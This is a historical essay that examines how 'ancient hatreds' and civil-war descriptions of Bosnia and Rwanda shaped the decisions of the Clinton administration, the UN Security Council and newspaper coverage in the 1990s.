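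The UN Security Council adopted the arms embargo about six months before the war in Bosnia began, so describing that war as a civil war or a product of ancient hatreds cannot have caused the embargo. At most, these descriptions made it easier to keep in place.

### Aid escorts, safe areas and the Srebrenica report

By February 1993 nearly 9,000 UN soldiers were protecting relief convoys in the former Yugoslavia, and Britain supplied more of those in Bosnia than any other country. The aid reached millions of people. But the convoys had to pass Serb roadblocks, so the soldiers needed the cooperation of the army that was besieging the people they fed. They therefore had to be impartial for practical reasons as well as on principle.

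The Security Council then gave the same force a quite different task. In April 1993 it declared Srebrenica a safe area, and it later added five more places. UN planners thought deterring attacks on all six would take about 34,000 more troops. The Council chose a "light option" of about 7,600. In June Major told the Commons that he was sending twelve Jaguar aircraft but did not have more British troops in mind.

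In November 1999 Kofi Annan, by then UN Secretary-General, reported on the fall of Srebrenica and the UN's part in it. He concluded that the UN had tried to apply the rules of peacekeeping where there was no peace to keep, and that its philosophy of impartiality and non-violence was wholly unsuited to the war in Bosnia. He thought that imposing the arms embargo had not necessarily been a mistake, but that the governments that kept it in force after Bosnia joined the UN had left a member state unable to defend itself and then had some duty to protect it.

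Annan had run the UN's peacekeeping department for most of the war, so the criticism covers his own decisions. It is persuasive about how peacekeepers and diplomats thought, but it explains the number of troops less well. The governments on the Council had seen a larger figure and chose a smaller one that they were more or less willing to supply, though the troops arrived slowly.

### Partition did not follow neatly

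The American and British governments officially opposed breaking Bosnia up, even though separating its peoples was the obvious remedy if they had hated each other for centuries. In September 1992, the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, said everyone at the London conference had agreed that Bosnia's neighbours should not partition it, in a remark that The Independent later reprinted.

The mediators Cyrus Vance and David Owen proposed keeping Bosnia as one state with ten largely self-governing provinces, drawn partly on ethnic lines. Clinton's new administration disliked the plan because it seemed to reward ethnic cleansing and looked hard to enforce. In May 1993 Clinton was wary even of safe havens, telling reporters that he did not want to be "recreating Northern Ireland or Lebanon or Cyprus" (American Presidency Project, *Exchange With Reporters on Bosnia*, 1993). Outsiders had spent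 years standing between hostile communities in all three places, so Clinton was using the idea of lasting hatred as a reason not to do the same in Bosnia. His administration accepted the division of Bosnia as a fact only in late 1994, and Daalder attributes the change to fear of a split in NATO.

### Clinton proposes to bomb

As a candidate in 1992, Clinton had supported air strikes to protect relief workers and suggested lifting the arms embargo on the Bosnian government. He ordered a policy review soon after taking office, and Christopher announced the results on 10 February 1993. Christopher gave "a resounding no" to the question of whether the world would tolerate ethnic cleansing, then listed food drops, tighter sanctions, enforcement of a no-fly zone and support for peace talks. He did not propose bombing or arming the Bosnian government's forces. In his memoirs he admitted that the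 language had been much stronger than the policy.

Within weeks the administration had softened its language, even as it moved towards stronger action. Serb forces attacked Srebrenica in March, and on 25 March Clinton's senior advisers began discussing air strikes and an end to the embargo. Three days later, on television, Christopher called Bosnia "a problem from hell". He said the hatred among its peoples was "almost terrifying" and centuries old, as quoted in *Collapsing Pluralism*, an essay on the history site Tropics of Meta. On 1 May, the day he announced that Clinton favoured stronger action, he described the war as a problem with "deep historic roots", according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Secretary of State Warren Christopher* (1993).

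Under the plan, which became known as "lift and strike", the Western powers would lift the embargo so that the Bosnian government could arm itself, and would bomb Serb forces while the weapons arrived. Christopher flew to Europe to persuade the allies, but they refused. Britain and France had soldiers in Bosnia whom the Serbs could attack or take prisoner. They would accept bombing only if American troops shared the danger, and Clinton would not send any. He also would not act without the allies, because he feared that Bosnia would then become an American responsibility.

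After that, Christopher began to assign blame more widely. On 18 May he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "there are atrocities on all sides" and that Bosnia was different from the Holocaust, since he had never heard of a genocide by Jews against Germans. He still called the Serbs the worst offenders and still recommended lift and strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *All Sides Share Guilt in Bosnia, Christopher Says*. Its reporter suspected that he was preparing the way for a retreat. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hard Facts in the Balkans* later treated his answer as the basis of American policy. The reporter's suspicion fits the order of events better, because the plan had already failed in Europe by 18 May.

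Officials' statements about American interests changed more clearly with the policy than their references to centuries-old hatred did. In quotations that Time arranged by date, Clinton said on 1 April that the country had "a national interest in limiting ethnic cleansing", and Christopher said on 3 June, after the plan had been abandoned, that Bosnia did "not involve our vital interests". Officials cited the hatred both while they were preparing to bomb and after they had given up.

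### What officials believed in private

Johnson (1994), a State Department officer, interviewed sixteen current and former colleagues for *The Pin-Stripe Approach to Genocide*. He argued that senior officials knew Serb leaders were committing genocide but would not say so plainly because that would increase the pressure to act. He considered the innocent explanation that they needed better proof of intent and of who gave the orders, but nobody had told the department or the CIA to look for that proof. An officer with no background in the Balkans and an intern just out of college were assigned to compile evidence of war crimes for the UN.

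In April 1993 Marshall Harris, who ran the Bosnia desk, drafted a statement saying that some of the Serbs' actions met the definition of genocide. Every relevant bureau cleared it, but the department never issued it. One official told Johnson that late on the day before Christopher's testimony in May, the secretary's office urgently asked the human rights bureau for information only about atrocities by Bosnian Muslims. Afterwards the bureau's acting head sent Christopher a memo reminding him that Serb forces were responsible for the vast majority of war crimes.

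Johnson and Harris were both arguing a case, and Harris had resigned in protest and gone to work for the congressman who put the essay into the *Congressional Record*. Caution about the word genocide also looks more defensible now than it did to Johnson, because the courts later found genocide only at Srebrenica. But legal caution can't explain a request for evidence against only one side. A CIA report later attributed nearly 90 percent of the atrocities to Serb militants, according to the Helsinki Commission's *Genocide in Bosnia* (2016), the transcript of a wartime congressional hearing.

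Johnson also reports what two senior State Department officials said in April 1993 at a lunch for Elie Wiesel, the writer and Holocaust survivor. Wiesel told them that the camps required outside intervention, whether or not the killing was genocide. Peter Tarnoff, an under secretary, acknowledged this but said that failure in Bosnia would destroy Clinton's presidency. Timothy Wirth, the department's counselor, agreed that the moral stakes were high but said that the survival of the "fragile liberal coalition" behind Clinton mattered even more. In Johnson's account, neither man appealed to ancient hatreds as a reason not to intervene.

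Some diplomats seem to have believed that ancient hatreds caused the war. Early in 1993 a French diplomat told a *New York Times* columnist that the Bosnians wanted to fight and had "hated each other for centuries". The remark sounds more like exasperation than a prepared excuse.

### The story of *Balkan Ghosts*

According to a much-repeated story, Robert Kaplan's *Balkan Ghosts*, a gloomy travel book about the region's grudges, changed Clinton's mind about lift and strike. The journalist Elizabeth Drew told the story in *On the Edge* (1994), her account of his first months in office. In early May 1993, while Christopher was in Europe, Clinton talked to his advisers about Kaplan's book. Les Aspin, the defence secretary, came away thinking that the president was losing faith in the policy.

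Kaplan replied in *After 'Balkan Ghosts'*, a Washington Examiner article written as American troops were about to go to Bosnia to enforce the peace. He had finished *Balkan Ghosts* in January 1991, before any fighting. Only four of its nineteen chapters dealt with Yugoslavia, and none was about Bosnia. He wrote that it would be frightening if a president had relied on the book for a military decision. He thought it more likely that Clinton "was casting around for any excuse not to act" and that the book supplied "handy ammunition". Kaplan had publicly supported lift and strike since the first half of 1993. He argued that killing on this scale required both a history of ethnic strife and a power vacuum, which Western confusion had created.

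Kaplan had a reputation to protect, and he played down what his book says about Bosnia. It describes the villages around Sarajevo as "full of savage hatreds", a line that Tropics of Meta quotes. The timing supports him, however. The allies had been rejecting the use of force since before Clinton is supposed to have brought up the book, and two weeks later his administration was still officially asking them for lift and strike. The book may have made Clinton less willing to push them, but Drew's story does not show that he would otherwise have bombed without them. Kaplan himself took a very dark view of Balkan history and still wanted to intervene.

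### The summer of 1995

The spring of 1994 comes close to a test of the opposite case, in which an official rejects the civil war description and defends involvement. Serb forces were attacking Goražde, another safe area, when Christopher appeared before sceptical senators on 21 April. Ernest Hollings called the war merely a civil war and not worth American involvement. Christopher answered that it was "more than a civil war" and that Serb aggression was "quite transparent", according to Giacomo's (1994) Reuters report, *Bosnia more than just 'civil war'*. When the senators asked why the administration would do more for Bosnia than it had for Somalia, Haiti or Rwanda, where the genocide was then two weeks old, Christopher said the difference was national interest.

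The Clinton administration publicly and accurately described who was attacking whom, and asked NATO for a much wider threat of air strikes. NATO carried out a few small strikes that year, but the sustained campaign did not begin for another sixteen months. In late 1994 the Serbs attacked the safe area at Bihać. Britain and France warned that they would pull their troops out of Bosnia if Washington insisted on large-scale bombing, and Clinton gave way.

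In June 1995 Clinton returned to the language of ancient hatreds. He told the television interviewer Larry King that the enmities in Bosnia went back 500 years, and some would say almost a thousand. Less than three months later, on 30 August, NATO began its air campaign against the Bosnian Serbs.

By then the risks had changed a great deal. After NATO air strikes in late May, the Serbs had taken hundreds of UN soldiers hostage, some of them British. In July they captured Srebrenica and Žepa. Major called the allies to London because, as he told them, he "did not believe that the international effort in Bosnia could continue" as before (John Major Archive, *Mr Major's Speech at Lancaster House*, 1995). UN troops then left the places where the Serbs could most easily seize them. Clinton had promised to send American soldiers if the UN force needed help withdrawing, so doing nothing might now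 mean sending an army to cover a retreat. Congress had voted to break the embargo by a margin large enough to override his veto. In August Croatia's army routed the Serbs on its own territory. The last trigger was a shell that killed dozens of people at a market in Sarajevo.

Clinton's description of the war in June was as fatalistic as anything Bush had said in 1992, but the bombing still went ahead. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a belief in ancient hatreds had been holding him back.

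Meyer thinks instead that from mid-1994 the administration based its whole policy on blaming the Serbs, and that naming "one guilty party in a complicated situation" made it easier to be tough. On this view the June remark was a lapse. He has a point about how the policy was carried out, because Washington condemned expulsions by Serbs while supporting a Croatian offensive that drove out Serb civilians. But American officials had been blaming the Serbs since April 1992, so while blame can help explain whom NATO bombed in 1995, it cannot explain why the campaign took three years to begin.

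### Vietnam, Somalia and the military estimates

People constantly compared Bosnia to Vietnam. On the programme *Nightline*, Ted Koppel asked Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated the Dayton agreement, whether Bosnia would be another Vietnam. Holbrooke dismissed the comparison, and explained off the air that the Viet Cong had been ideologues, whereas the Serbs were "just murderous assholes". Koppel replied sarcastically that he would now feel much better about sending his son or daughter there.

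The New Republic's *Beyond Words*, written just after Srebrenica fell, argues that Somalia did more than Vietnam to shape Clinton's policy. That is plausible for the later years. But eighteen American soldiers died in the battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, five months after lift and strike had collapsed, so their deaths can't explain the decisions of that spring.

The generals disagreed about whether bombing alone could defeat the Bosnian Serbs. The air force's chief of staff believed it could. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and John Shalikashvili, NATO's commander, thought it would also take substantial ground forces. In 1995 the bombing lasted about three weeks and worked alongside offensives by Croat and Bosniak troops. Ground forces were needed, as Powell and Shalikashvili had thought, but they did not have to include Americans or the hundreds of thousands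 of Western troops that Major had spoken of.

Descriptions of the war could have influenced these estimates. A planner who expects to hold down three peoples driven by hatred will ask for far more soldiers than one who expects to fight the small armed bands that Mueller describes. In August 1992, Bush cited both old animosities and difficult terrain when he explained his doubts about using force. The influence remains only a possibility, since planners also had ordinary reasons to be cautious about mountains, artillery and a well-equipped army.

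Describing the war as a feud might also have helped to justify the decision to send aid escorts in 1992, because it let leaders present convoys and talks as the most that outsiders could sensibly do. Once the escorts were there, their safety became the main European argument against bombing. The description could therefore have ruled out stronger action later, even if nobody still believed it. But both governments had other strong reasons to limit their involvement, so it is difficult to say how much the language added.

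The presence of allied troops in Bosnia best explains why lift and strike failed in May 1993, but it does not explain why Clinton refused to send American soldiers or to act alone. He most likely refused for the reasons his officials gave in private, which were fear of a damaging failure and of what it would do to his presidency.

### Clinton takes it back

In March 1999 NATO went to war again, this time over Kosovo, a province of Serbia where Serbian forces were fighting Albanian rebels and attacking Albanian civilians. Peace talks at Rambouillet in France had failed, and the bombing that followed lasted 78 days. Meyer regards the terms offered at Rambouillet as an ultimatum that NATO meant Belgrade to reject, and thinks the administration was following the example of its tougher policy in Bosnia.

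On 13 May, seven weeks into the campaign, Clinton told a group of American veterans that he had once or twice argued that Balkan wars were the inevitable result of centuries-old animosities, and that he regretted it more than he could say. He said he had since read a good deal of the region's history, and that its peoples had mostly lived together for centuries without anything like the present violence.

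Clinton may well have meant the retraction. His new account of the history was also more useful for defending a war than the old one, and he had ordered the bombing before he made the retraction. He kept one limit from 1993, telling Americans on the first night of the air strikes that he did not intend to put troops into Kosovo to fight a war.

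## How the United Nations described Rwanda in April and May 1994

On 21 April 1994, the day Christopher told senators that Bosnia was "more than a civil war", the UN Security Council voted to cut its peacekeeping force in Rwanda to about 270. UN officials and diplomats had spent most of the genocide's first two weeks trying to restore a ceasefire between the government and the RPF. A 1999 independent inquiry for the UN, led by the former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson, called this approach "a costly error of judgment". But it also blamed governments for lacking the will to act, and a better description could have saved lives only if it had changed what those governments or the peacekeepers did.

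### A force designed for two parties

Rwanda's government and the RPF had jointly asked for UN troops, and in October 1993 the Security Council created a mission to monitor the Arusha agreement between them. The plan included separate sectors for each army and for the demilitarised zone between them. David Hannay, Britain's ambassador to the UN at the time, recalled at a 2014 conference in The Hague that officials had presented the mission as a "classic, old style peacekeeping operation". The conference's discussion of the Council appears in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Failure to Protect*.

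Diplomats were also heavily committed to the agreement. In the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's conference report *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2014), Colin Keating, New Zealand's ambassador, said that its sponsors presented the accords to the Council "as if they were a piece of gold" and that members did not examine the advice carefully enough. When the war resumed in April, the natural response was to try to restore the agreement.

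In August 1993 a UN human rights investigator, Waly Bacre Ndiaye, reported that attackers in Rwanda were singling out Tutsi solely because they were Tutsi, and he discussed whether this might be genocide. Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who led the UN planning visit to Rwanda that month and later commanded the force, did not know about the report. He told the UN inquiry that if he had known about it, he would have reconsidered how many troops to recommend.

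The force was small for other reasons too. Dallaire's team wanted 4,500 troops, but the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, doubted that the Council would agree and asked for 2,548. The American delegation had suggested a symbolic 100. The troops served under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, which deals with the peaceful settlement of disputes, so they needed the parties' consent and were to fire only in self-defence. Under Chapter VII the Council can authorise force without anyone's consent. In November 1993 Dallaire drafted a rule that allowed his soldiers to use all available means to stop executions and attacks on refugees, but headquarters never formally replied.

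On 5 April, the day before the president's plane came down, the Council renewed the mission for less than four months. The American delegation warned that it would insist on ending the mission if the parties did not set up their transitional government, according to a Czech cable in the National Security Archive's *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2014), a collection of documents prepared for the same conference. The threat made sense if both parties wanted the UN to stay, but some extremists on the government's side wanted it to leave, and the inquiry concluded that the threat may have encouraged them.

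### The first reports from Kigali

The reports from Kigali had to cover both the murders and the renewed war, because the RPF battalion stationed there under the Arusha agreement had broken out of its compound and was fighting the Presidential Guard.

On 8 April Dallaire and Jacques-Roger Booh-Booh, the former Cameroonian foreign minister who headed the mission, sent a cable to New York. They described a "very well planned, organized, deliberate and conducted campaign of terror", begun mainly by the Presidential Guard, and mentioned the massacre of Tutsi. They also reported that most of their units had one or two days' drinking water left, and asked whether the mandate was still valid. Less than two days after the crash, headquarters therefore had a report that the violence was organised.

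Booh-Booh and Dallaire did not build on it. According to the United Nations inquiry, they soon concentrated on arranging a ceasefire, and their reports focused on talks with the army's leaders and the RPF. Headquarters was even quicker to consider ending the mission. On 9 April Iqbal Riza, who handled Rwanda as Kofi Annan's deputy in the peacekeeping department, cabled that the force could not carry out its mandate and might have to withdraw.

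Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers on 7 April. Belgium, France, Italy and the United States then mounted operations to evacuate foreigners, and the first French aircraft landed early on 8 April. Headquarters told Dallaire to help with the evacuation and to make every effort to remain impartial. He could exceed his mandate at his discretion if this was essential for evacuating foreign nationals, but the instruction made no such exception for Rwandans.

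On 11 April the Belgian peacekeepers left a technical school in Kigali where about 2,000 people had sought their protection. Soldiers and militiamen had been waiting outside for days, and they killed many of those left behind. The inquiry found that nobody could have doubted the risk. The decision to leave is hard to blame on a mistaken belief that the refugees were merely caught near a battle.

### Plans that depended on a ceasefire

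Belgium's foreign minister, Willy Claes, met the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, on 12 April. Claes argued that the peace plan was dead and that the parties had no way to talk to each other, so the UN should suspend its mission. Belgium would withdraw its own soldiers, the best equipped in the force, and it urged other governments to support a complete withdrawal.

Boutros-Ghali wrote to the Council the next day that the mission would become "untenable" unless another well-equipped contingent replaced the Belgians or Belgium changed its mind. He had asked for withdrawal plans in case they were needed. His staff soon insisted that he was not recommending withdrawal, but David Scheffer, an American official who dealt with Rwanda at the time, said in *Failure to Protect* that the letter had strongly influenced Washington's decision on 15 April to seek a full withdrawal.

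On 13 April Nigeria, acting for the Security Council's non-aligned members, proposed a resolution that would have enlarged the UN force and let it help restore law and order. Yet the draft, reproduced in an American cable in the National Security Archive collection, called the killing "mindless violence and carnage", named no killers, and singled out the RPF in its demand for a ceasefire. A government could therefore describe the violence as two-sided and still ask for more troops.

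Members were already discussing whether the force should protect civilians. Nigeria, Brazil and Djibouti liked the idea, but several others thought it would be nearly impossible, even with far more soldiers and weapons.

On 14 April Riza presented the Secretariat's plan. The parties would have about five days to agree on a ceasefire. If they did, most of the force, without the Belgians, could stay in Kigali (about 2,000 people), and the parties would have three weeks to return to the peace process. Alternatively, the UN could leave a political office with about 200 staff and guards. According to the United Nations inquiry, a peacekeeping department draft from the previous day would have required each side to accept responsibility for the safety of civilians in the territory it held. In government territory, this would have made the authorities whose soldiers were killing Tutsi responsible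 for their safety.

Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador, and others asked what would happen if there was no ceasefire within five days. On 18 April the Secretariat told the Council that ethnic killings were continuing, particularly behind government lines, and that the RPF would not agree to a ceasefire until they stopped. The interim government insisted that the RPF stop fighting first.

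In a cable that day, Annan's department said it intended to tell the Council that total withdrawal had to be considered because a ceasefire was unlikely. This followed logically from the department's own plan, but it assumed that the soldiers were there to supervise a truce rather than to guard people in a stadium.

Dallaire answered on 19 April that at least 250 troops should remain, because others would see a complete withdrawal as "deserting the sinking ship". He warned that people sheltering in places such as the Hôtel des Mille Collines were in danger of massacre, but also wrote that the mission was doing little for refugees beyond providing security, some food and medicine, and a presence. That evening the Secretariat decided to offer the Council a third option, strengthening the force.

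### The vote on 21 April

Boutros-Ghali seems to have understood that many more people would die if the troops left. According to Albright's cable in the National Security Archive collection, he told her on 20 April that pulling out would be easy, but that he would then have to take responsibility for fifty thousand more deaths. He also argued that Rwanda would need the troops to enforce a ceasefire if the parties reached one. His report to the Council set out the choices without formally recommending the larger force, although he later said that his spokesman had made his preference clear.

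The same day, Hannay told the Council that it would be better to shrink the mission deliberately than to let individual governments pull their soldiers out. Bangladesh, which supplied much of the force, was nervous about staying. Keating, the Council's president for April, reported that journalists were asking why the Council would not say who was responsible for the killing when it was receiving reports on this.

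The next day the Council unanimously adopted resolution 912, which cut the mission to about 270 people, who were to mediate, help with relief and monitor events. That number made sense for a mission of mediators, and it also suited governments that wanted their soldiers out of danger. The Secretariat's notes show that Nigeria still preferred to strengthen the force but gave up because the political will was lacking. Britain replied that Somalia had shown how quickly conditions could become dangerous.

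Keating apologised for the Council's failure when he addressed it twenty years later, in a speech reported in UN News' *Rwandan genocide*. He said officials had described events for several weeks "as simply a resurgence of the civil war", and nobody was telling the Council about the wholesale slaughter of civilians. Headquarters began to brief members properly only after Dallaire found ways around the mission's political staff. Keating also said the Secretariat had concealed Dallaire's warning of January 1994.

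The cables support him only in part. Members were arguing about civilian protection on 13 April. On 14 April the Secretariat told them that gangs, made up especially of Presidential Guards, had dragged wounded RPF members from an ambulance and killed them. The briefings seem to have omitted the point Dallaire and Booh-Booh had made on 8 April, that the killing was a planned campaign. Without it, members could think they were hearing about many murders in a lawless country at war. Keating's own press statement of 15 April did not mention the massacres and called a ceasefire the immediate priority.

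Michael Barnett, who worked at the American mission to the UN in 1994 and later wrote a book about the Council's decisions, found no record that the Secretariat passed on Dallaire's requests for reinforcements as clearly as Dallaire had made them. Chinmaya Gharekhan, who briefed the Council for Boutros-Ghali, kept saying that Dallaire could not offer options because the situation was too chaotic.

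### Kovanda and the change of description

The Czech ambassador, Karel Kovanda, began to distrust the Secretariat's interpretation after reading press reports and hearing from human rights groups. He reported in a cable of 25 April that a "clear genocide" was taking place. He compared the ceasefire negotiations to trying to persuade "Hitler to reach a ceasefire with the Jews", according to the National Security Archive.

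The comparison leaves out the RPF, an army that could have agreed to a truce. But it fits most of the victims, who belonged to no army and so could not offer to stop fighting in exchange for their lives.

On 28 April Ibrahim Gambari, Nigeria's ambassador, made much the same distinction in less startling language. He told the Council that a ceasefire could address the fighting between the two armies but would not affect the slaughter of civilians. Yet he also relayed the view of the UN's African members that a ceasefire, the usual first step, was the highest priority because it would create the right atmosphere for ending the slaughter.

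Boutros-Ghali dropped that description the following day in a letter to the Security Council, treating the massacres as a problem distinct from the war. He reported that some 200,000 people had died and asked members to consider "forceful action" to stop the massacres. He added that this would take resources on a scale that governments had so far been reluctant to contemplate.

Boutros-Ghali's new description was still inaccurate. Human Rights Watch points out that he blamed uncontrolled soldiers and armed civilians acting on "deep-rooted ethnic hatreds", although the government was directing the killing. People usually cite ancient hatreds as a reason to stay out, but he used a version of that account in his strongest appeal for intervention yet. He had stopped treating a ceasefire as a condition for protecting people, which probably shaped his proposal more than his explanation of the violence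 did.

### The interim government's seat

Rwanda had held one of the Security Council's rotating seats since January. A government that was directing massacres could therefore help decide how the Council described them. Secretariat officials and Council members told the United Nations inquiry that Rwanda's presence affected the quality of the information the Secretariat felt able to share.

Rwanda had the most influence over statements issued by the Council's president, because every member had to consent to them. On 28 April Kovanda proposed a statement that blamed the Rwandan government for genocide. The next day the Rwandan ambassador, Jean-Damascène Bizimana, spoke up for the first time in days to object to blaming government forces and to an arms embargo. American diplomats noted that Rwanda or its ally France could block a statement, whereas a resolution would go to a vote and expose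 Rwanda's isolation.

According to Human Rights Watch, China and Nigeria opposed the word genocide, as did the United States, which was avoiding it elsewhere too. France tried to play down the interim government's responsibility, and Britain's delegate called the draft statement "laughable" or something close to it. On 30 April, with his presidency of the Security Council due to end at midnight, Keating threatened to open the meeting to the public so that everyone could see what each government had said. The members then agreed on a text that used wording from the Genocide Convention but left out the word genocide. It described the attacks on civilians as occurring especially in areas under the interim government's control.

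On 16 May the interim government's foreign minister, Jérôme Bicamumpaka, took Rwanda's seat himself. He claimed that the RPF had killed hundreds of thousands of Hutu simply because they were Hutu, and that its soldiers ate their victims' hearts. He said his own government was holding meetings to calm the population, and that the killing had stopped except where the RPF was still fighting. In effect, he described an inter-ethnic war in which his side had suffered most. His description implied that the way to save lives was to stop the RPF, which was in fact the only force driving the killers from power.

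Five of the other fourteen Security Council members (Argentina, the Czech Republic, New Zealand, Spain and Britain) answered Bicamumpaka somewhat sharply. The rest spoke vaguely of a humanitarian catastrophe or said that the killings must stop, without saying who should stop them. Bicamumpaka's speech was too crude to have persuaded many people in the room, but his government still gained from every day that diplomats treated it as one of two legitimate parties.

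### Resolution 918 and the missing troops

The Council took almost three weeks to act on Boutros-Ghali's letter. On 3 May Gharekhan reported that no delegation supported enforcement and that all wanted both parties' consent. Three days later the Council asked Boutros-Ghali for contingency plans but told him it expected no firm recommendations. The American delegation would not accept any suggestion of a Chapter VII operation, so the members removed references to restoring law and order from the Council's letter.

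The Secretariat's language then became weaker again. On 6 May Booh-Booh's office proposed that the force should first stop the killing of civilians and only then work towards a ceasefire. In the paper it gave the Council on 9 May, the Secretariat described the task as ensuring "safe conditions" for displaced people and others in need, and ruled out enforcement. Headquarters knew about the massacres by this time, so ignorance does not explain the change. Officials probably described a task they thought the Council would approve.

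On 17 May the Council adopted resolution 918. It raised the limit on the force to 5,500, told the force to help protect civilians at risk, and imposed an arms embargo, which Rwanda voted against. The troops could now defend themselves against people who threatened the sites they were protecting, but the mission remained under Chapter VI.

By 25 July the force still had only 550 troops, a tenth of the authorised number. A few African governments had offered soldiers if others paid for and equipped them. By then the RPF had won the war and driven out the interim government. The Council's resolution of 8 June had used the phrase "acts of genocide", a compromise with China, but this did not make the troops arrive any faster.

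### Whether a better description would have changed the response

Belgium's conduct is evidence against the idea that governments held back because they misunderstood the killing. On 13 April, its ambassador described "widespread massacres" in a letter to the Security Council that also argued for suspending the mission. Its foreign minister, Willy Claes, once called the killing genocide in public, then corrected himself: "We are not using that word, but that's what it is." Belgium had lost ten soldiers in Rwanda and knew more about the country than almost any other UN member, but it still lobbied for the whole mission to leave.

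The RPF called the killing genocide on 13 April, earlier than almost anyone else. But on 12 May it said that a UN force of 5,500 troops was too large and that it preferred the mission's original size, arguing that only people in the south-western areas under government control might still need UN protection. The RPF was also winning the war, and a large force might have hindered it.

French diplomats played down the interim government's guilt, but in June France offered troops, and on the 22nd the Council authorised Operation Turquoise, a French-led force for south-western Rwanda. France and its partners were able to send thousands of soldiers, while the UN had found a few hundred for its own mission in two months. Human Rights Watch argues that France wanted to prevent an RPF conquest of the whole country as much as to save civilians. The French soldiers rescued thousands of people but also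 let organisers of the genocide escape.

Somalia explains more of the reluctance. After Somali fighters killed Pakistani and American soldiers in 1993, Clinton approved strict conditions for supporting UN peacekeeping, and the Secretariat became wary of taking risks. A UN commission on those deaths concluded in 1994 that the UN should avoid further enforcement operations in internal conflicts. This made the civil-war account somewhat more influential, because governments that classed Rwanda with Somalia could apply the same lesson. But members cited the dangers of Somalia even when discussing massacres.

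Still, the description affected what the UN considered. For more than a week the Secretariat gave the Council no plan for a larger force, although Nigeria had proposed one. Every plan it offered depended on the cooperation of a government that was killing its own citizens. Human Rights Watch believes that the Council's smaller members might have taken a stand earlier, and shamed others into joining them, if they had received accurate information in the first week. That is plausible for votes and statements but less so for troops, because the members who pressed hardest lacked large fleets of transport aircraft.

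The description may have mattered most for measures that needed no soldiers. Diplomats who hoped to mediate avoided condemning the interim government too bluntly. No major donor publicly threatened to cut off future aid to a government guilty of genocide, although officials gave some such warnings in private. On 22 April the American national security adviser, Anthony Lake, publicly called on four Rwandan officers by name to end the violence, but almost nobody followed his example. Nobody can know whether more such statements would have made local officials hesitate, but they would at least have made it harder for the interim government to present itself at home as a respected partner abroad. Such measures also faced other obstacles. When human rights groups asked Washington to jam Radio RTLM, State Department lawyers objected on the grounds of broadcasting law and free speech.

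### How many lives troops could have saved

At the end of April, Dallaire or another UN officer in Kigali told the press that the mission could immediately halt the militia's killings there if it received the necessary resources. Dallaire estimated that stopping the genocide would take about 5,500 soldiers. He meant a stronger force than the one he had, which on 7 April he had judged too weak even to rescue the ten captured Belgians. His claim depends on the soldiers being well equipped and allowed to use force, and on their opponents giving way when they met determined resistance.

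Colonel Scott Feil of the US Army reached a similar conclusion in *Preventing Genocide* (1998), a report for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict. He drew on a panel of senior officers from several countries, most of whom thought that a modern force of 5,000, arriving between 7 and 21 April, could have stemmed the violence in and around Kigali and kept it from spreading to the countryside. Their judgement assumes that governments would have had the troops ready almost at once, with air support and a mandate to fight, and that the killing was still spreading outwards from the capital during those two weeks.

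In *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention* (2001), the political scientist Alan Kuperman argued that Washington could not have known that a nationwide genocide was under way until about 20 April, because early reports described a civil war and came mostly from Kigali. By then, he estimated, about half of the eventual Tutsi victims were already dead. A large American force would have needed weeks to fly into a landlocked country with few usable airfields. Kuperman put the number of Tutsi killed at about 500,000. He estimated that the largest realistic intervention would have saved about 125,000 of them, a quarter, raising the number of survivors from about 150,000 to about 275,000. Smaller operations might have saved 75,000 to 100,000.

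Kuperman's figures are evidence against the claim that a late intervention could have prevented the genocide, but they also show how much depended on speed. If 250,000 people died between 7 and 21 April, the average was more than 16,000 a day. His starting date is the most debatable part of the calculation, because it depends on what officials had heard and whether they believed it. On 8 April, Dallaire and Booh-Booh had reported an organised campaign, but not the extermination of Tutsi across the country, and large massacres had not yet begun in Butare. An official who took their cable seriously had good reason to protect people in Kigali but could not have known how far the killing would go.

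Feil's officers may have been right about the capital but too optimistic about the rest of the country. The massacre at Musha, 40 km from Kigali, took place on 13 April, so a force that needed even a week to arrive would have been too late for many people outside the city. But the killers often left people alone while peacekeepers were guarding them, and they attacked the school in Kigali only after the Belgian peacekeepers had left.

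The United Nations inquiry argued instead that a force of 2,500 should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres. The UN had roughly that many people in Rwanda when the killing began, so Kuperman's argument about aircraft does not apply to them. But they were limited by a lack of supplies, poor training and confused command. The Bangladeshi contingent stopped obeying Dallaire within days, and describing the violence differently would not have solved its shortage of ammunition.

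A different vote on 21 April would not have brought reinforcements quickly. Sixty-nine days after the Council authorised 5,500 troops on 17 May, 550 were in Rwanda. At the same pace, a force authorised on 21 April would have had 550 troops there on 29 June. Keeping the troops already in Rwanda would have been more practical. The mission still had 1,707 on 20 April, and the UN flew most of them out over the next few days.

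## How newspapers described the two wars

Most people abroad learned about Bosnia and Rwanda from newspapers and television, and critics have long accused reporters of repeating the ancient-hatreds account. Several researchers have since checked the coverage. They largely agree that both African and Western papers at first reported the genocide in Rwanda as a civil war. They disagree about Bosnia, where one found signs of an ethnic war in every report and another found that British papers had blamed the Serbs from the first month.

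### Bosnia received far more coverage

Patrick (2016), in *A concern for humanity?*, compared how four leading American and four leading British newspapers covered the wars in Rwanda and Bosnia, using 114 days of each. He read the papers on microfilm because trial searches of digital databases had missed relevant articles. The Rwanda days run from 7 April to 29 July 1994, covering the genocide and the flight of refugees at the end of it. The papers printed 1,233 news articles about Rwanda on those days, and 3,028 about Bosnia on the days he chose for that war. The gap was proportionally wider on the opinion pages, with 383 comment pieces on Bosnia against 70 on Rwanda, and 454 readers' letters against 61.

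For Bosnia, Patrick picked four periods of about four weeks, each around a well-known atrocity: the discovery of the prison camps in August 1992, the shelling of a Sarajevo market in February 1994, the fall of Srebrenica in July 1995, and the attack on Sarajevo that August which led to NATO's bombing. Papers probably wrote more about Bosnia in those weeks than in most others, so the ratio of about two and a half to one overstates the everyday difference. But the Rwandan days were also unusual, because they covered the whole genocide, which killed several times as many people in three months as died in Bosnia in three and a half years.

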